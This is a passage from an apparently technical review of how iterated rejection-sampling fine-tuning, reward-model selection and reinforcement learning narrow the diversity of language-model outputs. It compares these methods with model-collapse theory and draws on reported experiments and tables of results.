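Training became much more stable, without a clear loss of performance, when the labels came from the original model's votes and stayed fixed. Shafayat and colleagues also avoided the collapse over three passes through the data by training on only the easiest third of the problems. The fixed labels still contained mistakes, so the collapse must have depended on the labels changing along with the model. Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning would update the votes only between rounds, which should slow this feedback but would not remove it.

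### Reward models and open-ended conversation

No vote or answer key can settle which reply is right for a request such as "help me apologise to a friend". The RAFT experiments measured diversity in this setting. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on human-preferred replies and trained a reward model that matched people's choices on 75 percent of held-out pairs. They then ran RAFT's best-of-K rounds on this fine-tuned model, starting each round from the previous round's weights, and compared the results with PPO, which used the same reward model and a penalty for departing from the initial model.

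| Model | Reward | Distinct two-word sequences | Different words per 100-word segment | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 0.250 | 0.597 | 145 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 0.581 | 161 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 0.85 | 2.18 | 0.237 | 0.588 | 158 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 0.605 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.29 | 0.258 | 0.611 | 156 |
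| PPO | 2.08 | 0.262 | 0.597 | 128 |

Training with RAFT on samples drawn below temperature 1 reduced both measures of variety, which are proportions, while training on samples drawn at temperature 1 increased them. The researchers tested all the models with the same settings. Longer replies lower the score for two-word sequences, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because the measure based on segments of equal length moved in the same direction. The result agrees with the earlier argument that sampling below temperature 1 sharpens the model.

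PPO scored slightly higher than RAFT with K = 32 on two-word sequences, but its replies were shorter, and RAFT scored higher on segments of equal length. These figures are not evidence that RAFT produced less varied wording than PPO, provided that the training samples were drawn at temperature 1.

Repeated best-of-K selection didn't reduce variety, although its effect compounds quickly in theory. One reason may be that the theory assumes repeated selection on the same prompt. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round from a collection of about 82,000, and the runs with K = 8 converged in 15 to 18 rounds. If no prompts were repeated, even 18 rounds would use fewer than half of the collection. Selection on one prompt could then affect later replies to another only through the shared weights.

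The table's metrics pool replies to 4,608 different prompts, so they show that RAFT can preserve a varied vocabulary, but not whether replies to the same prompt became more alike.

Llama 2-Chat is less direct evidence. Its developers used only rejection sampling through the fourth version and then added PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the best sampling temperature, meaning the one that produced the highest-scoring reply, changed during this training. After training on human feedback, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 for 10 to 100 sampled replies. This is consistent with sharpening, because a model with more concentrated probabilities would need a higher temperature to produce the same range of replies. However, the best temperature is not a measure of diversity, and it also depends on how the reward model scores unusual text.

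Comparing a finished chat model with its base model can't isolate the loop's effect either. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in this way. That chat model had learned from human demonstrations and from samples selected from the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs, and any of this training could have changed its diversity.

### Tone, format and viewpoint

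Developers often apply the same judge to a wide range of prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to choose one for fine-tuning. If such a judge gives slightly higher scores to numbered lists or a cheerful tone, it does so for requests about grief as well as spreadsheets.

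A judge's preference shifts outputs in the same direction across many prompts, unlike the random loss of strategies in small samples. Pooled measures can therefore detect it if they measure the right feature. The longer replies in most of the RAFT runs may be one example, but the increase nearly vanished with K = 8 at temperature 1.0, so the judge alone doesn't explain it.

A change of viewpoint is harder to detect. Suppose a model argues for each side of a contested question half the time, and a judge accepts 80 percent of replies on one side and 70 percent on the other. In the simple model above, the favoured side accounts for 66 percent of replies after five rounds and 79 percent after ten. Vocabulary and length could stay the same throughout, and accuracy can't be measured because the question has no correct answer.

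The same reasoning applies to constitutional feedback, in which a language model grades replies against a written list of principles. A principle that asks for balance might preserve several viewpoints within each reply while making the replies more alike. Song and colleagues' self-judging loop also uses AI feedback, but its tasks have known answers, so it provides no evidence about tone or viewpoint. Measuring diversity in tone and viewpoint would require sampling many replies to the same prompt after each round and sorting them by the position they take and how they present it.

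## Is this the same as model collapse?

Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning is only partly the same as model collapse, in which models degrade as each generation learns from the outputs of earlier ones. Both involve training on model-generated text, and in both, rare outputs can disappear because a limited sample often misses them. But rejection sampling filters the data, and a good filter adds information about which answers are correct, so accuracy can rise while diversity falls.

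### Early and late collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, which contain its rare outputs. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. Three kinds of error can build up. The main one comes from finite samples, which may contain no example of a rare output. The second arises when a model can't represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third comes from biases in the training procedure.

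Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data and generates all the data for the next model. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain eventually produces the same output forever, and that each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The same drift removes strategies when the loop keeps few accepted samples per problem.

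They also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the unfiltered continuations. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity on the test set from 115 to 34, where lower is better. Training on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would hardly ever have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

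The experiment doesn't isolate sampling error, because the researchers generated text by beam search, which here kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This favours probable text however many passages the model continues, so rare text would have been scarce in the training data even with unlimited prompts.

### How fast a bell curve narrows

The normal distribution gives a simple estimate of the speed. Draw n samples from a normal distribution, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the distribution for the next generation. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean (the maximum-likelihood estimate), its expected value after t generations is

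E[σ²(t)] = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²(0).

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the original variance is left after 100 generations, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. The variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, just as the chance that two answers use different strategies is multiplied by 1 − 1/K each round. The formulas match because variance is half the average squared difference between two random draws, so both quantities measure how much two outputs differ.

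The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations its expected squared distance from the starting point is 63 percent of the original variance, the same amount that the distribution has lost. If many people ran the process independently, their final distributions combined would be as spread out as the original, although most individual distributions would be much narrower.

A few wide distributions pull up the 37 percent average, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent of its variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the estimate, so the expected variance never changes. Yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves the same result for one dimension and at least three samples per generation. With this correction and 100 samples per generation, the median run would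 keep about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations, while rare runs with very large variances would hold the average at its original level.

Larger samples slow the process, and increasing the sample size every generation can stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives conditions under which the fitted parameters stay close to the true ones if the sample size grows fast enough. In the maximum-likelihood example, samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on would keep the expected variance above 98 percent of its original value indefinitely. Developers usually run the loop for only a few rounds, so they need this growth less. Five generations with n = 100 would reduce the variance by about 5 percent.

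### What a checker adds

Without a filter, each model's only link to the original data is the output of the model before it. A checker adds new information about whether each answer is correct. One measure of its effect is the KL divergence of the accepted answers from all the answers, which equals −log₂ Z bits when the model is right with probability Z. This is 0.32 bits for Weng's problem, where Z is 0.8, and 4.3 bits for a problem that the model solves one time in twenty. The checker's information doesn't distinguish one correct strategy from another, so it can't bring back a strategy that the model has lost.

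The checker also restricts where the model can drift. The mean of the normal distribution can wander far from its starting point, but in the loop the checker keeps wrong answers out of the training set, so any drift on the training problems is among correct answers.

As accuracy on a problem approaches 100 percent, Z approaches 1 and the checker accepts nearly everything. The loop then amounts to unfiltered retraining on correct answers, and the theory of model collapse describes it closely. Easy problems reach this point first, and further rounds on them can reduce variety without making the model more accurate.

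Researchers in the two fields also judge success differently. Those who study collapse usually treat the original human data as the target and often measure how well a model predicts human text. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the starting distribution includes wrong answers that developers want to remove. A model could move far from its original distribution and count as degraded by the standard of collapse research, while getting better at its task.

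### Theories of filtered retraining

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a filter that resembles a judge. A user sees K images from a generator and picks one, with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward of image x. The next model trains only on the chosen images. When K is very large, each round multiplies every image's probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales the results, so after t rounds the original probability has been multiplied by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model would produce the same distribution. Each additional round therefore weakens the penalty, as in repeated best-of-n selection.

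For any K, they prove that

E[e^r] after the round ≥ E[e^r] before it + ((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising until all outputs have the same reward. In the limit, expected reward reaches its maximum and the variance of reward vanishes.

This applies to Weng's problem if correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and the user chooses among four answers. Accuracy starts at 80 percent. After one round, the inequality guarantees at least 87.6 percent, and an exact calculation gives 89.9 percent. Accuracy rises more slowly than with a checker, which would reach 100 percent in the ideal case, because the user sometimes picks a wrong answer.

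Outputs can still vary when their rewards have no variance. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the process converges to the original model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions. With rewards of 1 and 0, this limit is the distribution that the ideal loop reaches in one round, and Weng's three strategies keep their shares of the correct answers. But if a judge gave one correct strategy a reward of 1 and another 0.9, the odds would shift further towards the first in every round, as they do when a judge accepts two strategies at different rates. The theorem is mainly about quality, and it implies a loss of diversity only among outputs with different rewards.

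The proof assumes a fixed reward with an upper limit, a model that can represent any distribution, and unlimited training data. To converge to the restricted distribution, the original model must also give the highest-reward outputs some probability. With unlimited data, rare strategies can't disappear by chance. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem for normal distributions assumes finite samples but no filter. A real loop has both finite samples and a filter, so neither theorem covers it.

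*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions and studies what happens when some of the people choosing the data are hostile. In its comparison run, which had no hostile choices and used small images from ten classes, the share of aeroplanes grew as retraining continued because they were the most preferred class. A filter that ranks images therefore reduced variety across the whole output.

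*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses where the system settles when human preferences change along with the model. It identifies both preference drift and diversity collapse as risks. Song and colleagues' self-judging experiments, in which the judge changes every round, are closer to this setting than to one with a fixed reward.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification, but their claim is about quality, not diversity.

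### Correctness can rise without a filter

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that outside information has entered the process. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". They sampled 10,000 new expressions at temperature 0.8, trained a new model from scratch on those alone, and repeated this for 50 generations without filtering the samples.

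The share of true expressions fell by about 20 percent in the first generation, then rose until every sampled expression was true by the sixth. Variety declined throughout, as measured by the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to the longer expression's length. The number of different expressions stayed stable at first, then fell to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21. From generation 39, the model produced only one expression.

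Correctness rose because the process amplified whichever kind of expression, true or false, was in the majority, as a second set of runs showed. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the model drifted towards producing only false ones. When they started with equal numbers of each, two of the five runs stayed balanced for ten generations, two moved towards true expressions and one moved towards false ones.

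Chance in sampling can't account for such a fast collapse. If each model had exactly reproduced the frequencies in its 10,000 samples, 39 generations would have removed only about 0.4 percent of the variety. Temperature is a more likely cause. In the simple model of temperature used earlier, at a temperature of 0.8, an 80 percent majority would grow to about 99 percent within five generations, which is close to what happened. That model also predicts that an even split can tip either way. But errors in training could also have contributed, and the researchers did not compare different temperatures.

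### Filters that use only the model's own judgement

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens of text and then continued its pre-training on them. It started each text from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

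Performance did not improve in any of these runs. With empty prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 when the researchers used the same training settings with real text from OLMo-2's second stage of pre-training, so the settings probably did not cause the declines.

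They also tried filtering for one round with the smaller model. It generated three times as much text as they needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. The diversity score is the average embedding distance between texts:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average benchmark score | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.9 | 0.242 |
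| One round, no filter | 59.5 | 0.234 |
| One round, lowest perplexity | 59.8 | 0.246 |
| One round, middle | 59.9 | 0.241 |
| One round, highest perplexity | 59.5 | 0.214 |

All these runs used an empty prompt, so the score compares different outputs for the same prompt. Keeping the most predictable text did not reduce diversity by this measure, while keeping the least predictable text did. Unusual texts can still resemble one another, for example if many are garbled in a similar way.

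Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between diversity and benchmark scores. In the larger model's first round with empty prompts, diversity rose from 0.237 to 0.248 while the average score fell. They conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on carefully designed pipelines that bring in intelligence from outside the model. Their results fit this explanation, but they tested only filters that add no new information. Costello and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their comparison, training on correct answers raised pass@20, while training on unfiltered answers lowered it.

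### Reusing the random seed

Software can also cause a rapid loss of variety. In *Break Step* (September 2026), Liu and Han traced one such loss to the random numbers used in sampling. They had base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters continue 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia articles, kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned the original weights on them. The filter rejected very short or repetitive texts but did not check whether the content was true.

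The text was generated with vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every possible token, divides each token's probability by its number and selects the token with the highest result. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, all the prompts share the same random numbers at each step, so vLLM selects a token with a very small number in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning makes that token more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, vLLM selects it even more often.

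Liu and Han measured variety by the distinct n-gram score for four-word sequences. These are the results for StableLM-2-1.6B at temperature 1.0:

| Seeds | At the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One for the batch, reused every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| One for the batch, changed every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| One per prompt, reused every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| One per prompt, changed every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

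With the first setting, every text contained the same phrase by the third generation. The filter couldn't prevent this because it checked each text separately, and a phrase that occurs once in every text doesn't make any one of them repetitive.

At temperature 0.7, reusing the batch seed made little difference, but variety fell slowly even with separate seeds, from 0.991 to 0.916 over six generations. At temperature 1.0 with separate seeds, it was still 0.999 after five generations. Continuing from the last model's weights instead of restarting from the base model gave almost the same result, 0.998. These scores may not reflect changes in strategy, since the metric measures wording and pools texts from different prompts. The score also stayed near 1 during a more obvious failure in another model, Granite-3.3-2B, whose text degenerated into brackets and punctuation.

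The problem could be worse in the loop, where developers draw many answers to the same prompt. If they submit one prompt as 32 separate requests with the same seed, vLLM can return 32 copies of one answer, which makes K effectively 1. Requesting all 32 answers in a single call avoids this because vLLM gives each one a different seed. Liu and Han found signs of such copying in the released data from a published collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. They do not claim that the copying explains the experiment's results.

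### Several models in place of one

In the normal-distribution example, separate runs narrow around different points, so several models together can retain variety that each has lost. Hodel and West (2025) tested a related idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each iteration, they pooled and shuffled the models' outputs, divided them equally among the models and continued training. They did not filter the outputs and, in the main experiment, generated text by beam search.

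A single model had the lowest perplexity on human text at first, but using four models gave the lowest average over ten iterations for both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, 16 was best. Using more models may help partly because the total amount of generated text was fixed, so each model trained on less of it. However, Hodel and West report that no single factor they examined fully explained the differences.

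"Diversity" in the paper's title refers to the number of models. The experiment measured perplexity, which is how well those models predict human text, so its results concern quality and don't show whether the outputs became less alike. In iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, pooling accepted samples from several models might bring back strategies that one of them had lost, but this experiment didn't test that because it had no checker and didn't count strategies.

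### Which results carry over to the loop

The experiments differ from the loop in their filters, and most also differ in what they measured:

| Study | Filter | Sampling | Starting weights | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None | Beam search | Best model on the original text | Perplexity on human text |
| Briesch and colleagues | None | Temperature 0.8 | New model each generation | Correctness; edits between outputs |
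| Nakamura and colleagues | None, or the model's own perplexity | Temperature not stated | Last model | Benchmarks, perplexity and embedding distance |
| Liu and Han | Length and repetition | Temperature 1.0 or 0.7 | Base, except in one run | Different four-word sequences |
| Hodel and West | None | Beam search; temperatures 0.5 to 2 in variations | Last model | Perplexity on human text |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also loses rare outputs through finite sampling, but the relevant sample is the set of accepted answers to one problem, which is much smaller than the whole training set. Wu and colleagues' rounds on GSM8K probably produced about 225,000 accepted samples, or 30 per problem. If each problem were independent and the fit were exact, four rounds would remove about 13 percent of the variety in strategy, whereas the loss would be negligible if all 225,000 samples came from a single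 distribution. The proof that all outputs eventually collapse to one is less relevant because it concerns an unlimited number of generations.

Sharpening at low temperatures should also carry over, since a checker does not reverse it. Liu and Han provide the better evidence here because they compared two temperatures directly, measuring the slow loss at 0.7 but not at 1.0. The seed problem applies to any loop that uses the same sampling software in the same way.

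The decline in quality seen in model collapse doesn't carry over to problems with a reliable checker, but it can occur with a fallible judge. Shafayat and colleagues' model, trained with such a judge, ended up answering every problem with the number 1, which resembles late collapse. Even a perfect checker prevents this decline only on the tasks it checks. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on school word problems got worse at algebra. No filter tests the model's algebra during such training, so errors there can accumulate much as they do in unfiltered retraining.

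## Do loops that also learn from rejected samples narrow less?

Loops that also learn from rejected samples probably narrow less, but only somewhat. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards outputs that fail the filter, whereas reinforcement learning can train the model to produce them less often. In direct comparisons, models that learned only from accepted samples lost entropy faster, and in one study they solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. But models that learned from both accepted and rejected samples also narrowed, in one case more than the model trained only on accepted ones.

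### Pushing answers up or down

Consider a problem with four possible answers. Three are correct strategies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fourth is a wrong answer with probability 0.4. A model computes such probabilities from scores called logits, written z, using the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose the model samples A, the checker accepts it, and a training step raises log p(A). The step adds 1 − p(A) to A's logit and subtracts p(j) from the logit of every other answer j, all multiplied by the step size. Pushing down the wrong answer reverses the signs. Its own logit falls by 1 − 0.4, and every other logit rises by that answer's probability. With a step size of 1, the percentages change as follows:

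| Update | A | B | C | Wrong answer | Effective number of correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 2.57 |
| Push A up | 53.6 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 23.8 | 1.84 |
| Push the wrong answer down | 41.4 | 24.9 | 11.3 | 22.4 | 2.45 |
| Half a step of each | 47.7 | 19.3 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 2.14 |

Both full steps remove a similar amount of probability from the wrong answer. The upward push moves all of it to A, along with some from B and C, while the downward push spreads it across A, B and C.

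More likely answers gain more of the probability. Even the downward push raises the odds of A against C from 3 to about 3.7. In Weng's problem, where one method has 60 percent of the answers, the same downward push would raise that method's share to 78 percent and lower the other two, from 15 to 12 percent and from 5 to 4 percent. If there were several wrong answers, some of the probability would go to them too.

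The contrast weakens over many draws, because the upward push would have favoured C if the model had sampled C. Averaged over everything the model might sample, a very small step that raises the probability of right answers has exactly the same effect as one that lowers the probability of wrong answers, because the two probabilities sum to one. Any difference in practice must come from limited samples, larger steps or other details of the algorithm.

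Limited samples matter most on easy problems. If a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, eight samples contain an average of 7.6 answers to push up and 0.4 to push down. The upward pushes nearly cancel out on average, but not in any one batch, and a strategy drawn more often by chance becomes more likely to be drawn again. When the model stops making mistakes, the downward pushes stop, but the loop keeps training on the correct answers it happened to draw, which is how drift removes strategies.

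### Training on one kind of sample

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems using accepted samples only, rejected samples only, or both. They sampled eight answers per problem at temperature 1.0 and graded them with a checker. Training always continued from the latest model. For evaluation, they drew 256 answers per problem at temperature 0.6, excluding the least likely tokens.

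| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Accepted samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Rejected samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, the model trained only on accepted samples did worse than the starting model at four attempts per problem and stayed behind at higher numbers of attempts. The model trained only on rejected samples gained nearly as much accuracy as models trained with PPO or GRPO and lost nothing at 256 attempts. Entropy on the test problems dropped quickly with accepted samples only, stayed close to its starting level with rejected samples only, and fell at an intermediate rate with both.

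Other experiments reproduce the entropy result but not all of the benefit. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that entropy falls rapidly when training uses only accepted samples. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, however, training on rejected samples alone merely matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses both kinds. The paper concludes that using either kind alone harms reasoning.

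Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on rejected samples alone. This did not happen when they also trained on accepted samples at a tenth of the weight, which gave 76.6 percent at pass@1 and 96.7 percent at pass@256 on MATH. Their experiments used only Qwen models, which already had strong mathematical ability. Lowering the probability of a rejected sample does not show the model a correct answer, so the method relies on the model already giving good alternatives a reasonable probability.

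### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to the loop in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They ran RAFT with a checker instead of its usual reward model. In each iteration, they drew four answers to each of 1,024 maths problems and trained the current model on the correct ones. They also tested RAFT++, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability, and GRPO, which used the same number of samples but also learned from the wrong answers.

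Xiong and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a lack of exploration, since a model with low entropy is less likely to try different reasoning paths. The final difference in average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, sampled at temperature 1.0, was small. With the Qwen model, RAFT++ scored 56.1 percent and GRPO 56.3 percent. With the LLaMA model, RAFT++ scored 27.6 percent and GRPO 28.4 percent.

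Besides their use of rejected samples, the GRPO and RAFT++ runs differed in how they weighted accepted ones. GRPO gives no weight to a problem when all four answers are correct, and gives an accepted sample a weight of 0.58 when three are correct and 1.73 when only one is. RAFT++ gives every accepted sample the same weight, so it trains much more on easy problems than GRPO does, and this alone could reduce entropy faster. Some of the early fall in entropy may also reflect RAFT++'s faster gain in accuracy, because entropy is measured over wrong answers as well as right ones.

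RAFT++ could also keep its entropy steadier without learning from rejected samples. By default, it stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20 percent within a batch. This limit restrains rare tokens most, since a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit to 28 percent for the LLaMA model, entropy became more stable and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

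Training on some rejected samples did harm. Plain Reinforce, which learns from all of them, reached 24.2 percent with the LLaMA model, well below RAFT++. Most of its disadvantage against GRPO came from training on problems where every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO skips these problems, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that they produce noisy and misleading updates. When no sample is correct, lowering the probability of the sampled answers may just raise the probability of another mistake.

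Adding rejected samples to ordinary fine-tuning can also make training unstable. Fine-tuning minimises −log p for accepted samples. Reversing the sign for rejected ones gives a loss with no lower limit, because log p falls without bound as p approaches zero, so training can keep reducing the loss by making one wrong answer ever less likely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RIFT* that this caused training to collapse. They switched to a more stable loss that uses all the samples and got better results than RFT on maths benchmarks.

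### Several rounds of DPO

Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with DPO over several rounds, using the Mistral-7B setup described earlier. DPO trains on pairs of accepted and rejected samples and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to a reference model. In the four-answer example, a pair containing A and the wrong answer raises A's logit, lowers the wrong answer's by the same amount, and leaves B's and C's unchanged. The last row of the first table shows a half-size step of this kind. It reduces diversity among the correct answers less than pushing A up does, but it still raises A's probability relative to B and C because the model sampled A.

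The results roughly matched this prediction. Variety in wording, meaning and equations also fell under DPO, among both correct and incorrect answers. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning, measured by embedding distance, and reached a higher greedy accuracy on GSM8K, 71.0 percent against 68.9. The advantage in variety is too small to show that rejected samples made much difference, and DPO's reference model could have contributed to it.

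Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on GSM8K may have harmed performance in algebra because it reduced variety. But lost variety alone can't explain the fall in overall accuracy, since DPO also reduced variety and overall algebra accuracy rose, even as the gap between easy and hard problems widened.

### Reinforcement learning also narrows

GRPO and PPO both learn from wrong answers, yet neither reliably preserves variety. Lee and colleagues measured a fall in the number of strategies under GRPO training. Their count is more direct evidence of lost variety than entropy is, because it excludes wrong answers and differences in wording.

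Under PPO, Zhao and colleagues' small models switched almost entirely to one answer format, which wasn't always the best one. When the researchers doubled the amount of tagged code in one model's earlier training, PPO made the model write almost only tagged code, even though its Python functions had been more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy fell. Penalising wrong answers did not stop the less accurate format from taking over.

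A stronger penalty for departing from the initial model preserved some variety. When Zhao and colleagues increased its weight from 0.001 to 0.01, some prose answers survived and pass@64 stayed stable, with similar accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares equally large sets of training problems and finds that the less diverse set usually leads to lower entropy.

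The downward pushes may still slow narrowing, even if they are too weak to stop it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that in PPO and GRPO they consistently work against the upward pushes, which fits with the idea that they help sustain exploration.

### Selection and reinforcement biases

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to two biases. They study an idealised model that receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer found during sampling and 0 for everything else, with a penalty of weight β for departing from the original model.

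Selection bias arises because training can reward a correct answer only if the model samples it, which favors answers that are already likely. A correct answer that is never sampled gets the same reward as a wrong one. In the four-answer example, eight samples have a 94 percent chance of including strategy A at least once, and a 57 percent chance of including strategy C.

Reinforcement bias means that more likely correct answers gain more probability. If sampling finds every correct answer, each one gains in proportion to its original probability. With β = 0.5, A rises from 30 to 45.9 percent, B from 20 to 30.6 and C from 10 to 15.3. A gains three times as many percentage points as C, but it also started with three times the probability, so their ratio stays at three to one, as it would in the ideal loop.

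Gai and colleagues describe this bias as sharpening the distribution, and it does concentrate the distribution over all answers, right and wrong. But their measure of diversity among correct answers, which equals the collision probability minus one, doesn't change when the probabilities of all correct answers rise by the same factor.

In this model, the narrowing among correct answers comes from selection bias. If sampling finds A and B but misses C, C falls from 10 percent to 2.4 percent, while A and B rise to 52.8 and 35.2 percent. The same thing happens in the loop when a strategy is missing from a small set of accepted samples. Lowering the probability of the wrong answers that were sampled would provide no training signal that C is correct.

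To reduce this narrowing, Gai and colleagues tested giving improbable correct answers a larger reward and improbable wrong answers a larger penalty. In one comparison, GRPO beat the starting model by 9.5 points at pass@1 but trailed it by 3.8 points at pass@8192. With the modified rewards, the trained model beat the starting model by 12.7 points at pass@1 and 1.6 points at pass@8192. Both versions learned from rejected samples, so the improvement came from changing how much each answer counted.

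### One contributor among several

Discarding rejected samples probably contributes to narrowing without being its main cause. The ideal loop discards them all and still preserves the relative odds of correct strategies. Real loops lose variety when they fail to sample some strategies, sample at low temperatures or fit a few accepted samples too closely. Learning from rejected samples does not directly correct any of these problems, but it can reduce the need to keep raising the probability of answers the model already favours. That would help most in loops that train the same weights for many rounds on problems the model mostly solves.

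Other design choices can matter more than whether a loop learns from rejected samples. Havrilla and colleagues' loop and Zhao and colleagues' loop both trained only on accepted samples and restarted from the base model each round. Havrilla's loop matched PPO's best pass@96 on GSM8K, and Zhao's kept a more even mix of formats than PPO but gained less accuracy.

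## Does it help to draw and keep more varied samples?

Choosing samples for their variety helps, but drawing more samples in the usual way does little. In one set of experiments on school maths, training on answers selected for variety raised two diversity scores by more than 40 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Having a model plan several strategies before writing its answers led to a larger gain in the number of problems solved. That result comes from a single round of training on small models, mostly with hard programming problems.

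### Keeping one sample of each kind

Suppose ten accepted samples for Weng's problem split 8, 1 and 1 among the three strategies. A model that reproduced these frequencies would have an effective number of strategies of 1.52. If the developers keep one sample of each strategy, each makes up a third of the training data and the effective number rises to 3. For each of the two rarer strategies, raising its share from 0.1 to a third cuts the chance that the next ten samples all miss it from 35 percent to less than 2 percent.

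Developers need a program that can tell strategies apart, and Yuan and colleagues compared lists of equations to do this. Their rule removed about nine in ten correct answers as repeats, but it can keep two versions of one strategy because it treats a change of order as a difference. If the eight per-minute solutions contain both 0.2 × 50 and 50 × 0.2, the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, which is still far more even than 80, 10 and 10.

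Equal weighting also has a drawback, because it promotes rare mistakes along with rare strategies. A solution to Weng's problem could subtract 50 from 60 and give $10 as her earnings. The arithmetic is valid and the final number is right, so the filter accepts it. If one accepted sample in a hundred makes this mistake, the mistake has a weight of 1 percent when the developers train on all of them, but 20 percent when they keep one sample for each of five equation lists.

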